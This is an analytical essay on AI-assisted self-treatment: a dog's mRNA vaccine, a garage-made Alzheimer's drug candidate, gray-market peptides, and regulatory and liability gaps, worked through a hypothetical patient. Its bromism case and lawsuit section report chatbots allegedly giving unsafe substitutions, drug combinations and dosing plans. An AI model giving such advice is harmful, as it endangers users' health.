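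Rosie's largest tumor shrank by half, according to POZ, or by about 75%, according to other reports. She became energetic enough to jump a fence and chase a rabbit. But she was also taking a checkpoint inhibitor, an immunotherapy that keeps tumors from switching off immune cells. Thordarson says it is hard to tell which treatment had more effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Science VP Kevin Weil hype AI-assisted dog cancer* (2026) reports that Egan Peltan, a chemical biologist who cofounded a biotech company, thinks the inhibitor is the more likely explanation. Conyngham says a chatbot pointed him to that drug too, so AI may have helped Rosie even if the vaccine did nothing.

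A third possibility is that the vaccine helped but the personalization did not. Steven Lin, a doctor at MD Anderson Cancer Center, has found that ordinary COVID-19 mRNA vaccines can make tumors more sensitive to checkpoint inhibitors. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give some dogs the inhibitor alone, some the inhibitor with an unrelated mRNA, and some the inhibitor with a personalized vaccine.

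One tumor kept growing, and early tests suggested that it differed genetically from the others. This fits the theory that the vaccine worked only on tumors that had its targets, but tumors in the same animal can also respond differently to a checkpoint inhibitor.

Rosie had died by August 2026. 新智元's *mRNA疫苗太慢，狗主人痛失爱犬！全球首个AI定制狗癌疫苗来了* (2026), a Chinese technology report, relays Conyngham's explanation that the next vaccine could not be made fast enough. The treatment may have given her extra months, but outliving her original prognosis isn't evidence that it did. In 2024, vets had given her only months to live, and she outlived that estimate before her first injection.

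Conyngham has since founded a company, Gamgee, to make such vaccines for other dogs. The company raised $4 million, according to Gamgee's *Launching with a $4 million Seed round led by Founders Fund* (2026). PYMNTS's *One Dog’s Cancer Vaccine Just Became a Real Company* (2026) reports that it is running trials in Australia and accepting cases from around the world. A trial that compared treated dogs with similar untreated ones would be much more informative than Rosie's case, even with only a few dozen dogs.

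### A drug candidate from a garage

Douglas Yao built a chemistry laboratory in his parents' garage in California and made a possible Alzheimer's drug there in 2025. The molecule, PAC-832, blocks a brain receptor called GalR1. This should raise levels of acetylcholine, a chemical that nerve cells use in memory. The Alzheimer's drug donepezil also raises acetylcholine, by a different mechanism.

Yao's company, Pace Pharmaceuticals, credits all the work to him, his father, ChatGPT, Claude Code and a laboratory robot, but doesn't say on its website which tasks the chatbots did. Yao writes that he designed the molecule himself. PAC-832 may therefore be a drug that a chemist designed with AI's help, rather than one that AI designed.

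He also drew on outside help and earlier research. BioCurious, a community laboratory, supplied equipment, cell-culture space and reagents. Researchers had been studying the target since the 1980s, as Pace Pharmaceuticals' *PAC-832* explains. Yao has a Harvard doctorate in computational biology, and 虎嗅网's *为什么AI圈总是爆出“手搓新药”的神话？* (2026), a skeptical Chinese commentary, points out that he and Conyngham both had strong technical backgrounds and a commercial interest in publicity.

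Yao and Yao describe the main experiments in *A selective, brain-penetrant GalR1 antagonist restores cholinergic signaling in vitro*. They gave mice scopolamine, which temporarily impairs memory, and measured how often a mouse visited the three arms of a maze in turn without repeating one, which would happen about half the time by chance. They also scored how much longer a mouse spent with a new object than with a familiar one, with zero meaning no preference.

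| Group of 25 mice | Maze | Object test |
|---|---|---|
| No scopolamine | 68.6% | 0.26 |
| Scopolamine only | 50.4% | −0.06 |
| Scopolamine and donepezil | 62.9% | 0.20 |
| Scopolamine and the highest dose of PAC-832 | 65.3% | 0.25 |

The improvements at the highest dose are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance. The Yaos assigned mice at random and tracked them with software, but they knew which mice had received the drug and may have handled those mice differently. Both men also work for the company that owns the patent.

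A larger problem is that scopolamine gives mice only one feature of Alzheimer's. It blocks acetylcholine signaling in young, healthy brains, so drugs that raise acetylcholine tend to do well in these tests. In people with Alzheimer's, nerve cells die, and donepezil, which raises acetylcholine, eases symptoms without stopping the cell death. PAC-832 may be useful if it works as well in patients as donepezil does, but nothing in the mouse data suggests it would do much more.

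The animal-ethics committee of Charles River Laboratories approved the mouse experiments, but PAC-832 has no approval for tests in people. The company says the drug has low toxicity, though it is still preparing the animal toxicity studies that normally come before Phase 1. Safety problems kept a drug that blocked a related receptor, GalR3, from getting past Phase 1.

In *Current work*, Yao argues that most of the expensive studies companies run before trials are unnecessary. He hopes to bring ten or more drugs to the start of trials and expects about one to succeed. At Citeline's 6.7% success rate, ten drugs would have a 50% chance of producing at least one approval (1 − 0.933^10). This assumes that his candidates are as good as the ones companies have studied at much greater expense. He would also save nothing on Phase 3, the most expensive stage, because a trial costs the same whoever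 developed the drug.

### Sid Sijbrandij's treatment

Sid Sijbrandij, who founded the software company GitLab, learned in November 2022 that he had osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, in his spine. He tells his story in The Cancer Letter's *From “default dead” to living the future of cancer care* (2026). Doctors removed the tumor and gave him radiation and intensive chemotherapy. He also took an experimental drug from Shasqi through expanded access, because the drug's trial had closed. His cancer went into remission for about a year and then returned, and his oncologist had nothing left to recommend.

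Sijbrandij then organized his own personalized treatment, which included an mRNA vaccine given at Houston Methodist Hospital. In August 2026 he wrote that doctors had found no measurable disease for over a year. He has said publicly that he used ChatGPT to research his illness, but it is unclear how much AI affected the choice of treatments. Doctors and companies supplied the treatments.

His recovery after doctors had run out of standard options is remarkable, but nobody can tell which treatment caused it. The vaccine was one of several treatments, and some of the earlier ones may have had lasting effects. His first remission lasted about a year, so he will need to stay well for longer before it is clear that the second is different.

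Sijbrandij's access to treatment was unusual too. The FDA quickly allowed him to take Shasqi's drug, as it does for nearly all such patients. Getting the company to agree is usually harder, but Sijbrandij was Shasqi's largest investor and a friend of its chief executive. Another patient could learn about such a drug from an AI system, but the system could not give them the same influence over the company.

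### Plans for taking what is already on sale

Most people who ask AI about treatment are not trying to invent one. OpenAI said in July 2026 that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week (Flinn, 2026, *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions*). A poll in March found that about a third of US adults had used AI for health information in the past year. A fifth of these users said a major reason was that they could not afford a doctor.

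AI's advice can be valuable. Joel Granoff, a health care consultant in Texas, had a suspicious spot on a prostate scan, but a biopsy did not confirm cancer and his doctor suggested waiting. He gave ChatGPT his images and the biopsy chart, and it replied that the needle had missed the suspicious area. Granoff does have prostate cancer. His question suited a chatbot because doctors could check the answer with another biopsy before treating him.

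*Buying outside the pharmacy*, a 2026 survey of 1,000 American peptide users by the telehealth company Sunlight, found that 75.5% had asked ChatGPT or another AI tool how much to take or how to mix their peptides. The share was 78.8% among those who had told their doctor about their peptide use, so AI advice does not seem to be only a substitute for medical care.

The survey also asked about visits to an emergency room or urgent care clinic because of a reaction to a peptide.

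| Group | People | Had such a visit |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 1,000 | 16% |
| Bought from sellers on social media or messaging apps | About 145 | 45% |
| Everyone else (calculated) | About 855 | About 11% |

These numbers do not show that AI advice caused the visits, because Sunlight did not publish separate rates for people who did and did not use AI. Buyers on social media may also take more products or riskier ones. Sunlight sells doctor-supervised weight-loss care, so it benefits if people are afraid of the alternatives. EMARKETER's *1 in 7 peptide users buy from social media sellers* notes that respondents included people taking prescription and compounded weight-loss drugs, so the survey does not measure the gray market alone.

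The 16% figure also looks high. Novo Nordisk estimated that 1.5 million Americans were using compounded weight-loss drugs, so a 16% rate would mean 240,000 visits. The FDA has about 1,720 reports for these products. Many reactions go unreported, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the survey attracted people with bad experiences or that some respondents misunderstood the question.

Interviews help explain why people turn to chatbots. In *$200 got me a vial of peptides in minutes*, a peptide user in New Zealand told Madden-Smith that using AI was "like having a doctor in your phone". Tim Piatkowski, who studies peptide use at the University of Queensland, said doctors often just tell users to stop, which ends the conversation. Some users who contact his helpline have a vial and an instruction to "use ten", but do not know ten of what. A chatbot could prevent some injuries by explaining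 the units correctly.

### How reliable is the advice?

In 2023 pharmacists at Long Island University put 39 real questions about drugs to the free version of ChatGPT and judged only 10 of the answers satisfactory. In one example dose conversion, the chatbot used the wrong unit and was off by a factor of 1,000. Today's models are far more capable, so these results are weak evidence of how often they make such errors. Semaglutide has official dosing instructions based on large trials, but researchers have never established an effective dose of BPC-157, so even a better model can't supply one. A chatbot that recommends a BPC-157 dose is probably repeating what sellers and other users have written.

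People can also fail to get the right answer from a model that is able to give it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025), 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and were asked what the condition might be and where to seek help. Some were assigned a chatbot, and the others used whatever source they liked. The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly, but people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the other group. Many chatbot users left out important details, and some did not follow good suggestions. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

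Missing context may also have contributed to a poisoning in the United States, which Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He became paranoid, hallucinated and spent three weeks in the hospital.

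His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told him. When they asked it what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide without a specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, but not in food. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that following an AI-generated protocol may require only a chemical sold online.

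The man also had no quick way to notice his mistake. Users of home-built insulin systems could check each change against a glucose reading minutes later, but bromide builds up in the body over weeks, and his judgment was impaired by the time he had symptoms.

### What AI makes cheap

AI has made it much easier to design a treatment, learn how to use it, and argue for it persuasively. Conyngham could plan a vaccine in his spare time, and he used chatbots to study tumor DNA and work through an ethics application. A patient can now produce a detailed protocol with scientific references in minutes. It may look much like a specialist's protocol even when no good evidence supports it.

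Success stories make the persuasion stronger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called his conversation with Conyngham the "coolest meeting I had this week". The Decoder points out that neither he nor the company's head of science mentioned the lack of evidence that the vaccine had worked. The public is less likely to hear about owners whose dogs died before a vaccine was ready, or patients who followed a similar plan and got worse.

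How much AI changes a patient's options depends mostly on what remains to be done after the design is finished.

| Treatment | What the patient still needs |
|---|---|
| Personal mRNA vaccine | A specialized laboratory and a clinician willing to inject it |
| New small molecule | A chemist who can make and purify it |
| New peptide | A manufacturer that makes peptides to order |
| Protocol using existing substances | A pharmacy, a shop or an online seller |

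Manufacturing was the bottleneck for Rosie's second vaccine, and Therapeutic Innovation Australia's *The story behind the headlines* (2026) emphasizes how much the first depended on publicly funded facilities. Peltan estimated that the whole treatment cost $20,000 to $50,000, compared with the $3,000 Conyngham paid for sequencing. Each new vaccine needs its own production run, so a second one costs much more to make than to design.

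Making a peptide is simpler, but AI cannot tell whether a vial is sterile or holds what the label claims. Madden-Smith bought a vial sold as retatrutide, and an infrared test could not confirm that it contained any peptide. A chatbot can calculate a dose correctly and still give the wrong answer if the label is wrong, as it often is on gray-market vials. Angela Tran, a doctor who advises Sunlight, says emergency doctors often deal with contamination rather than a dosing mistake.

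Gathering evidence from people remains the slowest part of developing a treatment. In October 2026, Merck and Moderna released Phase 3 results for intismeran, an mRNA vaccine that they make for each patient's melanoma. *These Melanoma Patients Got a Vaccine Made for Their Own Tumors* (Cara, 2026) reports that 82% of patients who received it with a standard immunotherapy were free of cancer after two years. Their cancer was substantially less likely to return than that of patients who received only the immunotherapy, a comparison that Rosie's case lacked.

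The result makes Conyngham's idea more plausible but does not show that his vaccine worked. Each vaccinated patient received a different sequence, so the trial tested the companies' whole method of choosing targets and making vaccines. Someone who chooses targets with a chatbot and has another laboratory make the vaccine uses a different method, which would need its own trial.

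## Where oversight of AI-generated treatments is missing in late 2026

Suppose Elena, a patient in the United States, has had unexplained pain for years. A general-purpose chatbot proposes a peptide that nobody has made before and writes a plan for taking it. Elena orders the peptide from a contract laboratory, which ships it as a research chemical. Her doctor refuses to prescribe it but agrees to order blood tests. Three weeks after her first injection, Elena is in the hospital with liver damage.

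Some law covers almost every step, but the people who could enforce it would know very little about what happened.

| Step | US law | Who could act | What they would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's advice | Device law, if FDA applies it, and state licensing and consumer law | FDA, state officials | Nothing, unless someone shows them the conversation |
| The design file | Almost none | Probably nobody | Nothing |
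| Manufacture and shipping | Federal drug law | FDA, customs officers | At most, that a parcel contains a research chemical |
| The doctor's care | State licensing and malpractice law | State medical board | What a complaint tells them |
| The injury report | Voluntary for doctors and patients | Elena, her doctor | The symptoms and whatever Elena remembers or kept |
| Compensation | State liability law | Elena | The conversation and the order, but perhaps not what was in the vial |

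### Is the chatbot a medical device?

US law treats a product, which can be software, as a medical device if its intended use is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports medical decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Roughly, to be exempt, software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a health professional's decision and let the professional check the reasons for its advice.

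Elena is not a health professional, so the exemption does not cover the chatbot's advice to her. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's other policies still apply to device software for patients, and the training organization CITI Program calls such software "generally device territory". But even without an exemption, software is a device only if its intended use is medical.

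OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* argues that this disclaimer should not settle whether the product is a medical device, because the FDA can also infer intended use from a product's design and from what the company knows about its customers. The argument is stronger for products built around health, such as ChatGPT Health and Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare, than for a chatbot like Elena's, which answers questions on any subject. Both health products launched in January 2026 and let users connect their medical records, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

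FDA has so far chosen not to test the argument. In January 2026 Makary, then commissioner, said the agency did not plan to regulate platforms that simply provide information, even if some of it is inaccurate. He mentioned ChatGPT as an example, according to Becker's Hospital Review. In September, MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots were still outside FDA's purview. The agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

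In August 2026, FDA asked for ideas in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The paper proposes judging risk by how strongly the software directs the user and how serious a wrong answer would be. Software that gave someone a plan for injecting an untested substance would rate high on both.

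The paper would still not help Elena. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that it does not identify which functions count as devices. FDA would evaluate finished medical products rather than the general models underneath them, and formal policy could be months or years away. After a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance took years to appear. By November FDA had received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

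### Free speech

Even a clear rule against risky medical advice might not survive in court, because the First Amendment limits government restrictions on speech. The leading chatbot case concerns a 14-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with a Character Technologies companion chatbot. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claims against the company in May 2025.

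Dobson Santiago (2026) explains in *The Listener's First Amendment* that the judge accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive information. She declined to decide, at that stage, whether the chatbot's output was speech. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed the question.

The Supreme Court has since made some professional advice harder to regulate. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) describes a March 2026 decision about a Colorado ban on conversion therapy for minors. The Court held that a law regulating talk therapy based on the counselor's viewpoint must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will make other laws on medical practice harder to defend, and the technology trade group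 NetChoice argues that the decision also protects AI output.

NetChoice's interpretation may go too far. A rule requiring chatbots to warn people about untested drugs would apply regardless of viewpoint, though companies could object to the government dictating what their products output. Dobson Santiago suggests that courts should protect the ideas in a chatbot's output but not the way a company built the system. He admits the two are hard to separate. A missing age check is clearly a design fault, but when a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the fault is in the words.

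A lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University could lead to a ruling on OpenAI's First Amendment defense. The victim's widow is asking a federal court to reject that defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### The design file and the laboratory

FDA's authority begins when somebody makes a peptide for people to take. Anyone may write down a peptide's sequence or send it to a friend, because the sequence alone is not a drug.

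Elena's peptide is legally a drug if the company that sells it intends it to treat disease or change how the body works. FDA usually proves that intent from the seller's website, as it did in its August 2026 letters to peptide sellers. Elena's laboratory has no page about her peptide and gave her no instructions, because the chatbot had already supplied them.

Saying nothing about the drug's use does not fully protect the laboratory, because FDA can also consider the circumstances of a sale, such as ready-to-inject vials going to a home address. Companies that ship unapproved drugs for laboratory research must take care to ensure that the buyer regularly does such research and will use the drug for it. The laboratory may have broken this rule if it asked Elena nothing, but it may have done nothing wrong if she lied about her purpose.

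In either case, the FDA would first have to learn of the sale. Inspectors can find a gray-market seller by searching for BPC-157, but they would have no name to search for here. If the laboratory is abroad, customs officers could stop the parcel, but they would see only a small amount of powder with a code on the label.

Biosecurity screening would not help either. Companies that make DNA to order often check who the customer is and compare each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, to find people who might build a weapon. They would not flag an experimental painkiller, because the screening does not predict whether a substance will damage the buyer's liver.

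### What the doctor may do

Elena's doctor holds a state license and could face discipline for supplying or injecting the peptide. Ordering blood tests for a patient who has decided to take something on her own carries much less legal risk. London clinics provided such tests for men who imported HIV prevention pills.

In *Grey-market peptides*, Monjur, Piya and colleagues (2026) advise Australian doctors not to judge these patients, so that the patients keep coming back. They also advise doctors to record the product's source, how much the patient took and any bad effects, and to report suspected reactions to the national regulator. They acknowledge that no evidence supports any routine monitoring. This lack of evidence is an even bigger problem for a new molecule. A doctor might sensibly check Elena's liver and kidneys and still miss damage to her heart.

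The lawful version of Elena's plan is single-patient expanded access, which would make her doctor the drug's sponsor. The application must include safety and manufacturing data, and an ethics committee must review the plan. Afterward, the doctor must report serious unexpected reactions to the FDA, within seven days if they are life-threatening. Unlike KJ's team, a family doctor with a chatbot's design would have almost nothing to put in the application.

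### Reporting an injury when the drug has no sponsor

Companies that sell drugs in the United States must report serious side effects to FDA, in principle even for some drugs that FDA never approved. But Elena's laboratory believes it sold a chemical, and it will probably never hear that she fell ill. Her doctor may file a report but does not have to. The October 2026 peptide policy requires reports only from those who compound the six peptides it covers.

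The chatbot's developer may hold the best record, since the conversation includes the sequence, the plan and perhaps Elena's first symptoms. The developer currently has no duty to report serious injuries that it learns the chatbot may have caused, but it would if FDA regulated the chatbot as a device.

If the doctor does file a report, it would link liver damage to a product that no other report mentions. Suppose 10,000 people inject peptides, one in ten is seriously injured, and one injury in 50 is reported to FDA, the same rate as in the earlier example of a hidden heart problem. FDA would then receive 20 reports for 1,000 serious injuries.

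| What people took | Injuries | Reports to FDA | Reports per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All took the same peptide | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Each took a different peptide | 1,000 | 20 | No more than 1 |

Twenty reports of harm from one little-known peptide could prompt an investigation, but the same number spread across 20 peptides would look unrelated. FDA might still find a pattern, but only if somebody recorded that the peptides acted on the same target in the body or came from the same laboratory or AI system.

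Good outcomes would also be weak evidence of safety. If one person takes a unique peptide without serious harm, the true risk of such harm could still be as high as 95%.

### Who pays for the harm?

At least four lawsuits filed in 2026 accuse OpenAI of giving harmful medical or drug advice:

- Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old, died of an overdose in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine the supplement kratom with the anxiety drug Xanax, according to CBS News.
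- A woman with epilepsy died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.
- David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and gave him dosing instructions before he was hospitalized, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.
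- A Florida man accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

These are allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable. The first three cases involve products that were already on sale, so they are closer to AI-generated protocols than to Elena's new drug.

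Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that the Nelson family's claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. A commentary from AEI, a think tank, identifies three unsettled issues in chatbot suits: whether a chatbot is a product or a service, whether it caused the harm, and whether the First Amendment protects its output. A Florida judge, however, let product claims against Character Technologies go ahead.

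Elena would find it especially hard to prove that the peptide caused her injury. Courts usually want evidence that a substance can cause a type of injury before they consider whether it caused that injury in a particular person. No such evidence exists for a peptide that only she has taken. Lawyers for OpenAI or any other developer could blame a contaminated vial, another illness or her own decision to inject.

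She has a good claim against the laboratory if the vial contained the wrong substance or was contaminated, provided she kept some for testing. If the laboratory made exactly what she ordered, it can argue that the fault was in her design.

### How the case would differ abroad

**The European Union** also regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is medical, but it defines that purpose by the manufacturer's labels, instructions and promotional material. A disclaimer may therefore protect a developer better there than in the United States. The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in regulated devices but does not make a general chatbot a regulated device.

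EU drug law reaches further in that a substance can be a medicine because of its effect on the body, even if the seller makes no claims. However, EU courts expect scientific evidence of that effect, which an untested peptide lacks. Member states may let a doctor order an unlicensed medicine for one patient's special needs, on the doctor's own responsibility. A patient like Elena in the EU might therefore have a simpler lawful route, if she could find a willing doctor and a suitable manufacturer.

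An EU directive will make it easier to sue over defective products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product, along with digital files that control manufacturing machines. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the company was careless, and a court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it too difficult for the claimant to prove. But the directive does not treat information as a product, so companies will probably argue that bad medical advice is only information.

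**Australia** defines medicines partly by what people are likely to take them for, so sellers are less able to avoid regulation by leaving out medical claims. Its medical device rules usually don't cover general chatbots if the developer gives them no medical purpose. Its regulator has been warning about imports of unregistered weight-loss drugs since late 2025, and Monjur and colleagues report that several counterfeits the regulator tested contained none of the advertised substance.

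In **New Zealand**, enforcement depends on a list of named substances. In April and May 2025, officials intercepted 56 parcels containing peptides or SARMs, a class of muscle-building drugs. B2B News, a business news site, reports that the regulator, Medsafe, could not seize substances missing from the official schedule, so it released them with warning letters. Medsafe made several peptides prescription medicines that December, but Elena's peptide would still not be on the list. The same article claims that Medsafe's oversight does not cover chatbots.

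### Which gaps are new?

Several of the gaps in Elena's case already exist for ordinary gray-market peptides. Sellers label them as research products, doctors do not have to report injuries, and officials cannot inspect every parcel. *Illicit peptides slip through gaps in US drug policy* (epocrates, 2026) summarizes a commentary by Piatkowski and colleagues, who say that one compound can be an approved medicine, a compounded therapy, a wellness product and an illicit drug at the same time, so no single agency or rule covers all its uses.

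AI makes it easier to create substances that are not on any list. BPC-157 is a chain of 15 amino acids, and there are 285 ways to swap one of them for another of the 20 standard ones (15 × 19). A new peptide escapes New Zealand's schedule, which restricts substances by name, but it stays excluded under the FDA's compounding list, which names the substances it permits. Regulators could cover new peptides by defining classes of substances, though a broad definition could also catch chemicals that real researchers need.

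AI also lets sellers avoid making claims about a product, because customers can learn from a chatbot how to inject it. This gap in oversight already exists for current peptides, since most users in Sunlight's survey had asked an AI tool for such advice.

The third new problem is that each patient may take a different drug. This would weaken most of the ways people discover that a drug is harmful, from injury reports to lawsuits, and would also make benefits harder to detect. This problem is still mostly a prediction, because manufacturing a personal peptide takes more effort than buying a popular one.

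### Acting against sellers and advertisers

Piatkowski and colleagues want governments to coordinate their existing powers. The FDA would send more warning letters and block more imports, while the Federal Trade Commission would pursue influencers who deceive their followers. Telehealth companies would face closer oversight, and social media platforms would limit promotion aimed at consumers. Monjur and colleagues want Australia to fine sellers and to subsidize approved obesity drugs so that fewer patients need a cheap substitute.

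Ads for problematic peptides quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, according to figures from the monitoring company LegitScript cited by B2B News. Removing these ads would probably affect many people who have not yet started using peptides.

The main objection to these measures is that buyers would go elsewhere. Piatkowski and colleagues themselves warn that sudden restrictions may push buyers toward unregulated suppliers, and nobody knows how many sellers stopped after a warning letter. The measures would also do little about Elena's laboratory, which did not advertise to her. Officials could instead require custom peptide laboratories to verify that their customers do research, but this would add paperwork for small research companies and would not bind laboratories abroad.

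### Duties for AI developers

The policy director of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illness, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health, according to MedTech Dive. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want FDA to hold developers responsible for generative AI devices because developers are best placed to evaluate them.

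State officials have started by targeting chatbots that pose as doctors. Pennsylvania is suing Character Technologies under its medical licensing law. The law firm Dechert says a New York bill would make chatbot operators liable even if they tell users that the chatbot is not human, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The state Senate passed the bill in May 2026, but LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows it back in a Senate committee in June. An earlier version left out developers that only license their technology to others, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. Laws against impersonation would also not cover Elena's chatbot if it never claimed to be a doctor.

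The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the objection that restricting a chatbot's output also restricts its users' freedom to receive information.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly designed framework could delay useful tools and discourage investment. Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over software that does a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. A December 2025 executive order also authorizes the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

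A ban on medical advice would also block answers like the one that helped Joel Granoff discover that his biopsy had missed a tumor. A narrower rule seems easier to defend. It could require developers to make their chatbots warn users when nobody has tested a substance in people, and decline to suggest a dose for it. Users would lose little, because no one knows the right dose. Some would guess a dose or switch to a model without such limits, so the rule would prevent only some injuries.

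### Testing services and registries

A public testing service could tell Elena whether her vial contained the peptide she ordered and whether it was contaminated. It could also keep a sample in case she became ill.

Testing costs much more per vial for personal products. If a full set of tests costs $500 (an invented figure), a seller with a batch of 1,000 vials pays 50 cents per vial, while Elena, who has ten, pays $50 per vial. Some tests also use up part of the supply. The more serious objection is that a clean result may reassure her about a peptide whose effects are unknown, so a certificate would have to state clearly that they are unknown.

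A patient registry would provide information that testing cannot. Patients would record the peptide's sequence, its intended target, the AI system, the laboratory, the amount they took and what happened. Researchers could then group similar peptides and notice, for example, that several designs aimed at the same receptor had damaged people's livers. Piatkowski and colleagues think research on peptide use and harm is feasible and regret how little there is.

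A registry's main weakness would be low participation. Fewer than half of the PatientsLikeMe members who started lithium supplied data for even two months, although they belonged to an unusually committed community. People who are very ill or have died will not report, and others may fear that the data will reach an insurer or get their doctor into trouble. A registry could therefore reveal dangers worth investigating but could not establish how common they are. It would be more useful if people enrolled before their first injection, because researchers would then know who had stopped reporting.

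### Supervised access in exchange for data

Regulators could also offer a legal supply to patients who agree to have their results recorded for research. A doctor would supervise the treatment, and an inspected laboratory would make the peptide after basic safety tests in animals. Unlike Right to Try, such a program would let FDA use the results freely.

Elena's chronic pain would suit a small experiment. Her pharmacist could give her six pairs of treatment periods, each with some weeks on the peptide and some on a placebo, in random order and without telling her which was which. If the peptide does nothing, the chance that she feels better on it in all six pairs is 1 in 64 (0.5^6). That would be better evidence than most gray-market users get. The method works only if the condition is stable and the drug's effect wears off quickly, and it would not reveal slow or rare harms.

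Safety tests could cost more than one patient can pay, and if the program skipped them, doctors would be supervising treatments without knowing how dangerous they were. Companies might also use the program to sell unproven drugs indefinitely, as critics fear will happen with the plausible mechanism framework. A time limit and a ban on profits would reduce that risk but give companies little reason to take part. A legal route might also attract people who would never have ordered a peptide from a laboratory.

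### Should adults be free to experiment on themselves?

Some people would object to all this supervision. Jessica Flanigan's argument that competent adults may take unapproved drugs applies to Elena, who deceived nobody and risked mainly her own health. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) similarly welcomed the FDA's light regulation of consumer health AI.

US law already gives Elena much of this freedom, because it generally does not punish her for injecting the peptide. The dispute is over whether other people may help her. A libertarian can fairly reply that permission to take a drug means little if nobody may make it.

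But respecting Elena's choice does not require letting a laboratory sell her a contaminated vial or a chatbot present a guess as an established dose. Rules on purity and honest warnings would leave the choice to her and make it better informed. They would not solve the harder problem that nobody can yet tell her what the risks are. Supporters of self-experimentation have good reason to want her results recorded, since the next person with a similar design could then make a better decision.
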